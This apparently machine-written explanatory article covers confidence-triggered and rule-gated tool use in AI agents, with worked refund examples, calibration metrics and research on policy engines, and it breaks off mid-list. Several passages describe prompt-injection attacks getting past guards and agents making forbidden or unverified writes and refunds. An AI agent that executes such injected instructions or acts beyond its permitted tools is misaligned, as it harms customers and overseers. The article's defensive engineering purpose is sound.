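# Fallback and confidence-triggered tool use in AI agents: how the policies work and how they fail

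## What a tool policy decides, and what "low confidence" can mean

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. By itself, the model only produces text, so it cannot open a customer's file, look up today's price or send money. To do these things, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function such as a search, a database query or a payment. Some calls are not worth making, and some fail. The tool policy is the set of rules, thresholds and learned habits that determine whether the agent calls a tool and what happens next. These are usually split among program code, written instructions to the model, and the model's training.

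### The agent loop and what a call costs

The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model reads the user's message and replies with either ordinary text or a request that names one tool and gives the values to pass to it. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result and either makes another request or answers the user. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." A policy can therefore act before a requested call runs, by having the software refuse it, insist on another call first, or bring in a person.

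Every call adds at least one round trip, so the user waits, and the model has to process the result. Some tools also charge per use. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports web-search bills of $0.94 and $5.80 for GPT-5.5 on a task of 500 requests to describe a named thing. These sums are small, but a busy service would pay them many times a day.

A call can also make the answer worse. Wu and colleagues ran the same requests with search forbidden, with search compulsory, and with the model free to choose. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, handled 150 of the 500 requests well without search. Compulsory search lowered its factual accuracy on 48 of those and improved it on 154 of the other 350. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 when it never searched, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it was free to choose, in which case it searched on 32% of requests. A policy with perfect hindsight,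 taking the better of the two outcomes for each request, would have searched on 39% and scored 0.94. Some of that gap must be luck, because picking the better of two runs also benefits from random variation between them. Even so, GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as that policy and gained nothing over never searching, which suggests that it often searched on the wrong requests.

Some tool calls are wasted and can be avoided. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), using a signal read from the model's internal state cut tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. The best baseline methods cut calls by only 4.2% at similar accuracy.

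### One refund request

Consider a support agent for an online shop. It has a record search that costs $0.05 a query, a fraud check that costs $1, and a tool that issues refunds. The refund tool costs almost nothing to call and is by far the most expensive to call wrongly. A customer writes that a $120 coffee grinder never arrived, and wants the money back. The policy has to decide something at each of these points:

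1. Whether to look anything up. The model could write a fluent reply at once, but its training told it nothing about this order. A sensible shop would not leave this to the model. It would have an eligibility rule, a written, machine-checked condition under which a call is permitted, forbidden or required first: no refund without an order record.
2. What to search for. The customer gave a name and no order number, and two customers share the name. The agent can search anyway or ask.
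3. Whether the result is usable. The search may return the order, the other customer's order, or nothing.
4. Whether to pay for the fraud check. Suppose the record shows the parcel as delivered on Tuesday. The customer says otherwise, and a dollar might settle which is right.
5. Whether to issue the refund, for how much, and whether a person must approve it.
6. What to do if the refund call times out. The money may or may not have moved. Trying again could pay the customer twice. The policy needs a fallback sequence, an ordered list of things to try when a call fails.
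7. What to tell the customer, including anything the agent failed to establish.

Fixed rules can handle some of these. For others, especially the fraud check, developers often want a confidence gate, a step that compares a confidence score with a threshold and then makes or withholds the call. This definition leaves open what the confidence is in.

### Low confidence points in opposite directions

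Answer confidence is the estimated probability that the agent's answer is right without the tool. When it is low, the agent should use the tool to find the answer. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the earliest gates of this sort, in which the model drafts an answer and calls a tool only if its uncertainty about the draft is high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UALA, an agent that answers directly when its confidence is above a threshold chosen on a small set of trial cases, and otherwise uses its tools.

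Call confidence is the estimated probability that a proposed call is the right one with the right arguments. When it is low, the agent should hold back. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the software check this estimate before executing any call, mainly because some actions, such as transferring money or deleting data, are irreversible. *MICE for CATs* (2025) also uses call confidence to weigh the risk of a call against its reward.

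Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, built a gate that withholds calls. The model generates its call several times, a small trained classifier looks at how much the versions differ, and if the classifier's uncertainty estimate is too high, the software replaces the call with "I don't know". They score an agent by subtracting incorrect calls from correct calls and dividing by the total, so an abstention, a refusal to act, counts as zero. On requests that none of the available functions could serve, the filter raised a small Llama model's score from 0.025 to 0.229. This is a fair test of a gate in front of a refund tool but a poor one for a gate in front of a record search, because the score doesn't penalize a withheld search, which in the shop leaves the agent with a customer waiting and no new information. Broecker and colleagues say practitioners can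 change the penalty for a wrong call, but the problem here is the zero for an abstention.

A policy that bases both decisions on one confidence score will go wrong in one direction or the other. Suppose the agent's confidence that a customer's claim is genuine is 0.4, and the developer has written a cautious rule that prohibits tool calls below 0.7. The rule rightly blocks the refund, but it also blocks the fraud check, the one call that could have moved the score to 0.1 or 0.9. The opposite rule, to call a tool whenever confidence falls below 0.7, leads the agent to run the fraud check. But if the refund tool is on the same list, the rule also allows a payment when the evidence for it is weakest.

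Scoring answer confidence and call confidence separately avoids this confusion. Answer confidence is 0.4, but call confidence for the fraud check might be 0.98, since there is little doubt about which customer to check or how. Call confidence for the refund cannot be higher than 0.4, even if its arguments look correct, because the refund is right only if the claim is genuine. Lin and colleagues also conclude that the decision to call and the final answer need separate calibration and thresholds, because a wasted call and a wrong direct answer do different damage.

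Even a good call-confidence score can be misread. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may be uncertain about a step because it doesn't know the right action or because several actions are right. If the agent could find the order equally well by email address or by postcode, repeated attempts will disagree, and a filter that treats disagreement as low confidence will block a good search.

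### Tools for evidence, for verification and for changing the world

How much a doubtful call matters depends on what the tool does. An evidence tool, such as the record search, brings in facts that the agent lacks. A verification tool tests something the agent already has, such as a calculation, a piece of code or a customer's story. A world-changing tool, such as the refund tool, changes something outside the agent. A mistaken search costs five cents and causes a little confusion, while a mistaken refund costs $120 and leads to an awkward letter. Oh and colleagues make this distinction for robots, where gathering information reduces uncertainty while changing the state of the world increases commitment and risk. It applies fairly well to shops too.

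The contrast between evidence and verification comes from *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which found that the two affect confidence differently. The study compared a small model's stated confidence on questions that the model (3 billion parameters) got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in the wrong answers rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.948 in a version trained to search. On one set of mathematics problems, it fell from 0.971 to 0.890 in a version trained to run code. The researchers' explanation is that search returns noisy text that looks like support, whereas code either works or doesn't. Larger models may behave differently. The shop's fraud check doesn't fit neatly into either category. The agent uses it to verify, but a fraud score is itself an uncertain estimate, so there is no reason to expect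 it to lower the agent's confidence the way a program crash does.

In deployed systems, the most important label is whether a tool changes anything. The Model Context Protocol is a shared standard for connecting models to tools. A post on its blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, and whether an agent can safely call it again with the same arguments. The standard treats an unlabelled tool as one that makes changes, possibly destructive ones, and is unsafe to call again. The labels are only hints, and a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so an organization that needs a guarantee has to enforce it in its own software.

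The refund tool warrants the extra caution. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, partly on simulated customer service involving refunds, bookings and cancellations. Across all the models, the most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

### Measuring whether a score is any good

A gate can only be as good as the confidence score it uses, whether that score comes from asking the model for a number, comparing repeated answers, or another method. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Three measures recur in the research.

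Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Zero is perfect. The Brier score, which needs no groups, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is again better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

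Suppose the support agent judges ten refund claims and gets six right. Three invented scoring methods rate the same ten judgements:

| Method | Confidence it assigns | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.6 to all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.95 to the six right, 0.85 to the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 0.8 to five (four right), 0.4 to five (two right) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

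The flat method is perfectly calibrated but useless for a gate, because any threshold lets through all ten judgements or none. Lin and colleagues make the same point about constant scores in general. The inflated method has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score of the three, yet a threshold of 0.9 would separate right from wrong perfectly. Finding that threshold, however, requires a stock of past cases with known outcomes. A developer who read the scores as true probabilities and set the gate at 0.8 would let through all four mistakes. Moving a threshold can correct for inflated confidence, but only if the scores differ between good and bad judgements.

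Real scores look more like the mixed row, or worse. Ye and colleagues tested confidence in single function calls across eight open models, and the best methods reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. Predicting the outcome of whole conversations is harder. Oh and colleagues tested how well three simple scores predicted whether an agent would complete a simulated retail customer service task. The AUROC was between 0.575 and 0.597 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.468 and 0.523, about chance, for Kimi-K2.5. Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration in recent models. Ranking had also improved on customer service, but it had not clearly improved on general assistant tasks and had got worse in some of the latest models.

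### Signalled and unsignalled failure

All of this concerns the decision to call a tool. Zhang and colleagues observe that most methods address only that decision and have no way to handle errors in what the tool returns.

A signalled failure is a failed call whose response indicates the failure. Under the Model Context Protocol specification (2025), for instance, a tool that fails returns a result marked "isError: true". An unsignalled failure is a call that reports success but returns content the agent cannot properly use. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) rightly defines usable content relative to the question, since a record that answers one query may be worthless for another. It classes server errors and timeouts as signalled failures. Its unsignalled failures include corrupted, redacted or outdated values, responses that are cut short or lack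 the field in question, and empty results.

Empty results are hard to handle because they are sometimes correct. If the support agent searches for earlier refund claims by this customer and the tool reports success with no rows, the customer may have a clean history, or the tool may have searched the records of a different person with the same name. The response is identical in both cases, and it contains no error code to trigger a retry. An agent that treats the empty result as a clean history will become more confident that the claim is genuine, perhaps confident enough to skip the $1 fraud check and pay.

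## Rules that say when a tool may or must be called

The shop can stop its agent from paying an unchecked claim with an eligibility rule, provided the software that runs the agent's calls enforces it. The software then blocks the refund tool until the fraud check has come back. Writing "Always run the fraud check before a refund" only in the model's prompt makes the check more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

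### How a rule engine decides

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a system as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, where a policy engine evaluates each call before the tool receives it, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes. Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, or write them in English and let the service translate. Each rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who is calling which tool, and where) and, if needed, a condition on details such as the amount of a payment. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out how the engine combines them:

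1. If any forbid rule matches the call, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if at least one permit rule matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

Engineers call the last step default deny. An agent cannot use a tool for which nobody has written a permit. Here is a first set of rules for the shop, in plain pseudo-code:

```
PERMIT record_search
PERMIT fraud_check
PERMIT issue_refund   WHEN the amount is at most $500
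FORBID issue_refund   WHEN the money goes to a gift card
```

A $120 refund to the customer's own card matches the third rule and no forbid, so it goes through. The same refund to a gift card matches both refund rules, and the forbid overrides the permit. A $600 refund to the card matches no rule, so Cedar denies it by default. Cedar lets a developer add an "unless" clause to a forbid, but the clause only lifts that forbid and never grants permission.

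These rules limit the size of a bad refund, but they don't check that the agent looked up the order. Plain Cedar cannot check this from the agent's history, because its engine gives the same answer to identical requests whatever happened between them (InfoQ, 2026). This makes decisions easy to audit but rules out conditions such as "only after a fraud check". AWS's newer language, Dogwood, keeps Cedar's permit and forbid rules and adds conditions on what has already happened in the session.

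### A call the agent never proposes

Even an engine with a full history runs only when the agent proposes a call. If the agent never proposes the fraud check, the engine never applies the rule that the agent must run it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own rule engine, which provides safety (forbidden calls don't run) "but not liveness" (required things eventually happen).

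A rule can, however, hold back a later call that the agent needs in order to finish. The shop can replace its permit for refunds with a stricter one:

```
PERMIT issue_refund   WHEN
    record_search has returned this order within the past hour
    AND the amount is at most the price in that record
    AND ( the record shows the parcel as undelivered
          OR fraud_check has returned "clear" for this order
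             within the past hour )
```

The agent can still skip the fraud check, but then it cannot pay a refund on a disputed delivery. If the software returns the reason for the denial, the agent can run the check and try again. The last condition also saves money, because the shop spends the dollar only when the record contradicts the customer's claim. The shop also has to remove the old permit, because one matching permit is enough for Cedar to allow a request, and the looser rule would keep letting refunds through.

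This method works only when a consequential call follows the check. If the agent skips the record search and tells the customer that the parcel arrived on Tuesday, it has made no call, so no rule applies. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, found a similar gap when they put a rule engine in front of agents under attack. Attacks that did harm through the text of the reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the guard and 41.0% without it.

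According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the engine logs a request when it authorizes a call, a response when the tool returns successfully, and an error when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. The refund rule therefore says "returned" because a rule that required only a fraud-check request would accept a check that timed out. Requiring a response excludes the timeout but can still accept a failure that raises no error, such as an empty search result. Matching a field in the response catches many of these failures. In an example from AWS, the agent may transfer money only to an account number that an earlier lookup returned, so the rule blocks the transfer if the lookup was empty or the agent invented the number.

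The shop may also want each fraud check to cover only one refund. In AWS's version of this rule, a completed payment uses up the approval. If the refund tool moves the money and then returns an error, the log shows no completed payment, and the approval can be used for a second refund. Sankar and colleagues' engine, LeanGuard, records the call before the tool runs, so the approval counts as used even if the refund's outcome is unknown.

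### What happens when a fact is missing

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns a company's written policy into rules of two types. A precondition blocks a call until its condition holds, while a prohibition blocks a call while its condition holds. The shop could write its fraud rule either way, and the two versions look interchangeable:

| Fraud result on file | Precondition: refund only if "clear" | Prohibition: no refund if "suspicious" |
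|---|---|---|
| Clear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suspicious | Blocked | Blocked |
| None | Blocked | Allowed |

The precondition and the prohibition differ only in the last row, where the check never ran or timed out. The precondition blocks the $120 refund, while the prohibition allows it and leaves no sign in the decision that a check was missing. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization. But when the fraud service is down, a precondition stops every refund on a disputed delivery, so the agent needs a fallback sequence.

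A rule worded like a precondition can fail like a prohibition. In Cedar, the rule "Forbid refunds unless the fraud result is clear" produces an error if the software supplies no fraud result with the request. The engine then ignores the rule, under a principle that Cedar's documentation calls "skip on error", and any matching permit lets the refund through. The blog One Cloud Please describes a case in which a forbid was meant to keep outside callers away from an administrators' endpoint. For outside calls, the field that marked internal traffic was missing rather than false, so the engine skipped the forbid and allowed the connection. The source code of version 4.11.0 of Cedar's core library has no other way of handling errors.

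Putting the requirement inside the permit is safer. If that rule is skipped, default deny blocks the refund unless a broader permit matches. LeanGuard avoids the problem by denying calls when data is missing. It allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds, and no relevant rule has produced an error.

Missing history works the same way. AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a limit on the number of calls therefore resets in each new session. A customer-support system that opened a new session for each message could issue more than three refunds despite a limit of three. Under the stricter refund rule, the engine could wrongly refuse the payment, because an empty history contains no record search.

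### A test on simulated bank customers

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested how a precondition affects task completion, using 97 banking tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The agent must verify the customer's identity before any write, which is a call that changes the bank's data. A task succeeds only if the agent makes the required calls and the final database matches a reference copy, so one wrong write usually makes the task fail.

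The comparison covered three agent designs, all running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The baseline agent had the bank's instructions and all the tools, with no gate. A phase-based agent moved through fixed stages such as verification, planning and execution. Program code chose the stage, limited the tools available in it, and sent the agent back to verification if it reached execution too early. The third design, PreconditionGateAgent, added one rule to the baseline: software intercepted any write attempted before verification had succeeded and replaced it with a request to verify.

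| Design | Writes before verification | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In 4.3% of tasks (1.4% of write calls) | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
| Phase-based | In 4.4% of tasks (1.8% of write calls) | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| Gate at the tool call | 0 of 467 write calls | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

The phase-based design failed because its check controlled how the agent moved between stages, not the writes themselves. When the code misjudged the current stage, the agent could issue an unchecked write. The agent also completed much less work because the design restricted its tools and repeatedly prompted it to try again.

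The zero is unsurprising, because a gate that intercepts every early write will let none through if its code works. At the baseline's rate, the 467 calls would have included only six or seven early writes anyway. The more useful finding is that the gate did not reduce task success. Success rose from 0.462 to 0.490, but that is within the noise, since repeat runs of other designs on this model varied by about three tasks. But the gate cost about two and a half times as much per task as the baseline, which Lim and colleagues attribute to longer conversations.

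The test is limited to one model and one run per task, and the researchers gave the agent exactly the documents it needed, which no real bank could do. DeepSeek-v4-Pro also rarely broke the rule in the first place. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote before verifying in 41.7% of tasks, would have been a harder test of whether an agent can recover from frequent denials. These rates also depend on the simulated customer. Qwen3.5-Flash's rate fell from 32.0% to 10.4% when Lim and colleagues replaced a weak simulator with a stronger one.

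Yu and colleagues tested compiled rules on airline and retail customer service, using a model that often broke the written policy. Without the rules, 66.3% of the airline agent's data-changing calls violated the policy; with them, 2.6% did. In retail, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The rules preserved or improved task success in both settings. The airline result needs some care because the agent also made fewer data-changing calls with the rules (116, down from 353), and a looser reading of the policy's confirmation clause puts the starting violation rate at 36.8%.

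### Rules over whole sequences of calls

The refund rule looks back from one call. A policy can instead describe an entire permitted sequence. In Sapien, the refund might look like this, with a dot for "then":

```
record_search . fraud_check . issue_refund(amount = price in the record)
```

The software tracks the agent's progress and allows a call only if it continues a permitted sequence. After the record search, a refund is out of order, so the software denies it. A policy can also allow choices, repetition, and separate tasks whose steps mix in any order.

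Sapien has a language model write a new policy for each request. That model initially sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so malicious text in a search result can't influence the policy. If the request delegates the details to a document, such as a to-do list, the model writes the remaining rules after the agent has fetched it. Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on 97 short tasks, and the agents completed one to five fewer tasks than without a policy. The researchers then looked for any permitted sequence of tool calls that would achieve an attacker's goal, assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks. On longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools the task needed, they ruled out 62–85%, compared with 22–35% for a simple list of allowed tools. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average long task took 679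 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy.

LeanGuard uses rules that people review in advance. A developer can require that something happened at the previous relevant step, happened at some earlier point, or has remained true since a particular event. The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's engine follows the formal meaning of the rules. They tested five small and medium-sized models on customer-service tasks. Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls across 28 of roughly 1,390 conversations, and with it they executed none. Task success fell from 72.7% without LeanGuard to 68.9% when denials gave no reason. When denials identified the failed rule, success was 70.9%, and the difference from the unguarded agents could easily be chance.

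A separate security test of LeanGuard shows that an overly strict policy can block legitimate tasks. The success rate of attacks planted directly in the agent's instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the agents permission to read data but not to change it, so most tasks that needed a change failed. In the shop, a policy like that would block all refunds, including honest ones.

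*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to catching a call that the agent would never propose. The agent must first write a plan in a small formal language, setting out its calls and the conditions for each branch. A checker program then examines every path through the plan before any tool runs. In the paper's example, a plan to cancel a flight booking looks up the reservation, checks that the customer booked within the past 24 hours, and cancels. The airline also requires a check that the customer has not already flown. Because the plan lacks that step, the checker rejects it and sends the agent back to repair it. The same method can require a step after a call, such as reading a file back after writing it. For the shop, the checker could reject any plan that refuses a claim without a record search, provided the plan represents the refusal as an outcome the checker can test.

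Agents don't always follow a good plan. With plan checking but no gate on individual calls, GPT-5.4-mini stayed within the rules on 80% of airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash on 56%. Soteria adds a gate that checks each call against the rules, and with it every model complied on all 207 tasks across three benchmarks. The rate of tasks completed without a violation was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative for each model and benchmark. These results call for some caution because He and colleagues corrected and added rules while auditing them. Planning also raised GPT-5.4-mini's cost on an airline task from $0.031 to $0.125, because Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

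### Wrong facts, wrong rules and fallible judges

A rule engine can work correctly and still approve the wrong refund. If two of the shop's customers share a name, the agent may search by name and pick the wrong customer's order. The condition still holds, because the record search did return "this order". NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that a check took place, but a real record belonging to someone else can still satisfy it. A rule that also compares the record's customer number with that of the signed-in customer would catch this error. LeanGuard's proof likewise assumes that the software reports the facts correctly. In its customer-service tests, a language model stood in for the screen on which a customer confirms an action, and Sankar and colleagues found that the model sometimes produced false confirmations.

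Translating a written policy into rules introduces other errors. A sample policy in AWS's guide to Cedar is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. Larger errors are common when a language model does the translating. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that point. The NOMOS compiler finds this kind of defect by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the facts those tools can establish.

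A rule can also be well formed and mean the opposite of the policy. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Because the rule's structure was valid, Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. A shop with records of past refunds could run the same test before turning on its rules, although a rule that never blocks anything would also pass.

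Some conditions can't be written as exact rules. A program can check that a refund is no larger than the order's price, but not whether the customer's explanation is plausible. Sapien lets policies use a language model to answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. Malicious text in the document could fool that model, though the exact rules on recipients, amounts and order of calls would still limit the damage. But on the short tasks, 82% of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text rather than on which tool the agent called.

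AgentCore rules can also use a score from another system, such as an estimate of how likely a message is to be an attack. Such a rule acts as a confidence gate, and the engine applies it exactly as written, even when the score is wrong.

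## Confidence signals used to trigger a tool call

To get a score for the confidence gate on the $1 fraud check, the shop's software could ask the model for a percentage, read the probabilities the model computes as it writes, or compare several attempts at the same answer. It could also ask the model whether it needs help, or run a small classifier on the model's internal activity. These signals differ in cost, in the access to the model they require, and in how well they identify the requests where a tool would help.

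### What each signal reads

| Signal | What the software reads | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A percentage the model writes | Text only | A few words of output |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each piece of a draft answer | Token probabilities | Almost none once the draft exists |
| Agreement | How often repeated answers match | Text only | One more run per sample |
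| Self-asking | The model's "yes" or "no" on whether it can manage without tools | Text, or token probabilities for a graded score | One short question |
| Hidden-state probe | The model's internal activations | The model's internals | Under a millisecond, plus training |

Stated confidence works with any model, including those available only through an API. But Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers, which makes the threshold hard to tune. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) tested stated confidence as a search trigger on 500 questions, using an early ChatGPT model. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the agent's tool calls from 97 to 1,109, because many of its confidence scores lay between those values. Accuracy fell from 37.2% to 34.4%.

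A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in doing so computes a probability for every possible next token. If the two tokens of a draft answer had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the software could multiply them (0.45), average them (0.7) or take the lower one (0.5) to get a confidence score. The product shrinks as answers get longer, and an average can hide one low-probability token in a long answer. Some services do not return these probabilities, and Han and colleagues chose their version of ChatGPT because it did.

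Han and colleagues measured agreement by generating nine more answers with some randomness and calculating the share that differed from the model's main answer. If six of the nine match, the uncertainty is 3/9, or 0.33. An exact comparison treats "NYC" and "New York" as a disagreement, so semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues warn that this grouping is harder for actions. Different database queries may return the same rows, and identical calls may return different results if the data changed in between.

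In self-asking, the software prompts the model to say whether it can solve the task without tools, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". A gate can use this signal before the model has started writing an answer.

A hidden-state probe can also provide a signal before the model writes its first word. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The probe is a small classifier trained to predict from those numbers, for example, whether the model will answer wrongly. It takes little compute to run, but the developer needs labelled examples and access to the hidden states, which is not available for many commercial models.

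### Early gates

Han and colleagues built UALA, an agent that answers directly when its confidence is high enough and otherwise uses its tools. After a search, it applies the same threshold to the new answer and asks a person if its confidence is still too low.

To set the threshold, the researchers gave the model training questions and kept those it answered correctly without tools. For the token-probability version, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the uncertainty scores on these correct answers. About one correct answer in ten should therefore trigger a needless search. The researchers didn't use wrong answers to set the threshold, so the method doesn't limit how many of them the model gives without searching.

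These are the results for ChatGPT on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia pages:

| Method | Correct | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tools | 34.8% | 0 |
| Majority vote over nine answers, no tools | 39.4% | 0 |
| Tool loop on every question | 32.0% | 2,114 |
| UALA with token probabilities | 38.2% | 403 |
| UALA with agreement | 39.8% | 1,183 |

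UALA clearly beat the agent that searched every time, even in the version that made only a fifth as many calls. It took about 3 seconds a question, compared with 12. But a majority vote without any tools did about as well, so on these questions the gate helped mainly by avoiding bad searches.

The token-probability gate sometimes avoided too few tool calls. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LLaMA2-70B scored 64.7% without tools and 56.7% with the gate. The score rose to 69.8% when the agent fell back on the model's own answer whenever a tool loop ended without one, so many of the loops must have ended that way. This fallback suits an exam, but it can't help a support agent that fails to find an order, because the model has no answer of its own to give.

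On HotpotQA, the token-probability version rescales the probabilities of the answer's tokens so that they add up to 1, then computes their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. The rescaling discards their overall level, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 gets the same score as one with 0.3 and 0.3. Longer answers generally score as more uncertain, so the gate may have worked partly by sending long answers to the search tool.

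Zhang and colleagues call such threshold gates "simple but brittle". Han and colleagues acknowledge that each new task needs its own choice of signal and its own trial questions.

Lin and colleagues describe similar triggers in systems that fetch documents for a model to read. These systems date from 2023 and 2024, and some predate UALA. FLARE (2023) drafts the next sentence of an answer and, if any token's probability falls below a threshold, searches with a query built from that draft. DRAGIN (2024) combines token uncertainty with signals from the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier words while producing the next one. A simpler rule from 2023 triggers a search whenever the question concerns an obscure person or thing, regardless of the model's confidence, because models answer such questions less accurately.

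*TAPS* (Taktasheva and Dalton, 2025) later used a gate of this type in an assistant that turns requests, such as a flight booking, into function calls that respect the user's standing preferences. The gate controls a tool that labels each preference with the function and argument it affects. The model drafts its function calls, and the software computes 1 minus the probability of the draft. If the result exceeds a threshold, the software runs the labelling tool and the model drafts again. Low confidence in the drafted calls thus triggers a tool call instead of blocking one, which is safe because the labelling tool only improves the draft and executes nothing.

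For GPT-4o, running the labelling tool on every request lowered the share of perfect outputs from 56.3% to 55.5%. The uncertainty gate ran the tool less than half as often and raised the share to 58.6%. A policy with perfect hindsight would have reached 65.9%. Part of that gap is due to chance, but uncertainty was also a weak signal, with a correlation of only about −0.45 with output quality across the models tested. Taktasheva and Dalton conclude that uncertainty may not be the best way to detect when a tool will help.

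### When2Tool and the cost of discouraging tool use

None of these experiments varied the need for a tool in a controlled way. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduces a benchmark, When2Tool, that does. It has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools, and covers three kinds of need:

| Kind of need | An easy task | A hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 20 + 20 | Multiplying numbers in the billions |
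| Knowledge | The capital of France | The year of an invented treaty that appears only in the benchmark's database |
| Execution | The output of a one-line program | The output of a program with 20 rounds of calculation |

Each kind has five environments with single questions and one with chains of three questions, where each answer feeds the next. The 2,700 test tasks are split evenly among easy, medium and hard. The researchers first had six open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, answer without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium tasks and 15.5% of hard ones.

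When tools were available, the models overused them. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be careful, so the researchers varied the instructions. Asking for tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Describing tools as expensive and asking the model to use them sparingly had a much larger effect on the single-question tasks:

| Difficulty | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy |
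|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 points |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 points |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 points |

The warning reduced both needless calls and calls that the models needed. Each call cut on a hard task reduced accuracy nearly three times as much as one cut on an easy task. These are averages over six models, and the results varied widely. Qwen3-14B lost 16.3 points overall, while both Llama models became slightly more accurate. Without testing its own model, a shop that writes "the fraud check costs $1, so use it sparingly" in its prompt can't predict whether the agent will skip pointless checks or important ones.

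Telling the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting did not solve the problem either. It eliminated more calls on easy tasks, but performance on hard tasks still declined. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model wrote that it would use a tool but never produced a valid call.

### Reading the need for a tool from hidden states

The researchers then looked for a better signal inside the models. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model had failed it without one. On 900 labelled tasks, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict this label from the model's hidden states at the end of the request, before it wrote anything. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 for the smallest model to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. Even with 90 training tasks, it stayed above 0.81 for every model.

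Their method for acting on this signal, Probe-and-Prefill, has three steps:

1. The model reads the request, and the software copies its hidden states.
2. The probe converts them into a probability that the task needs a tool.
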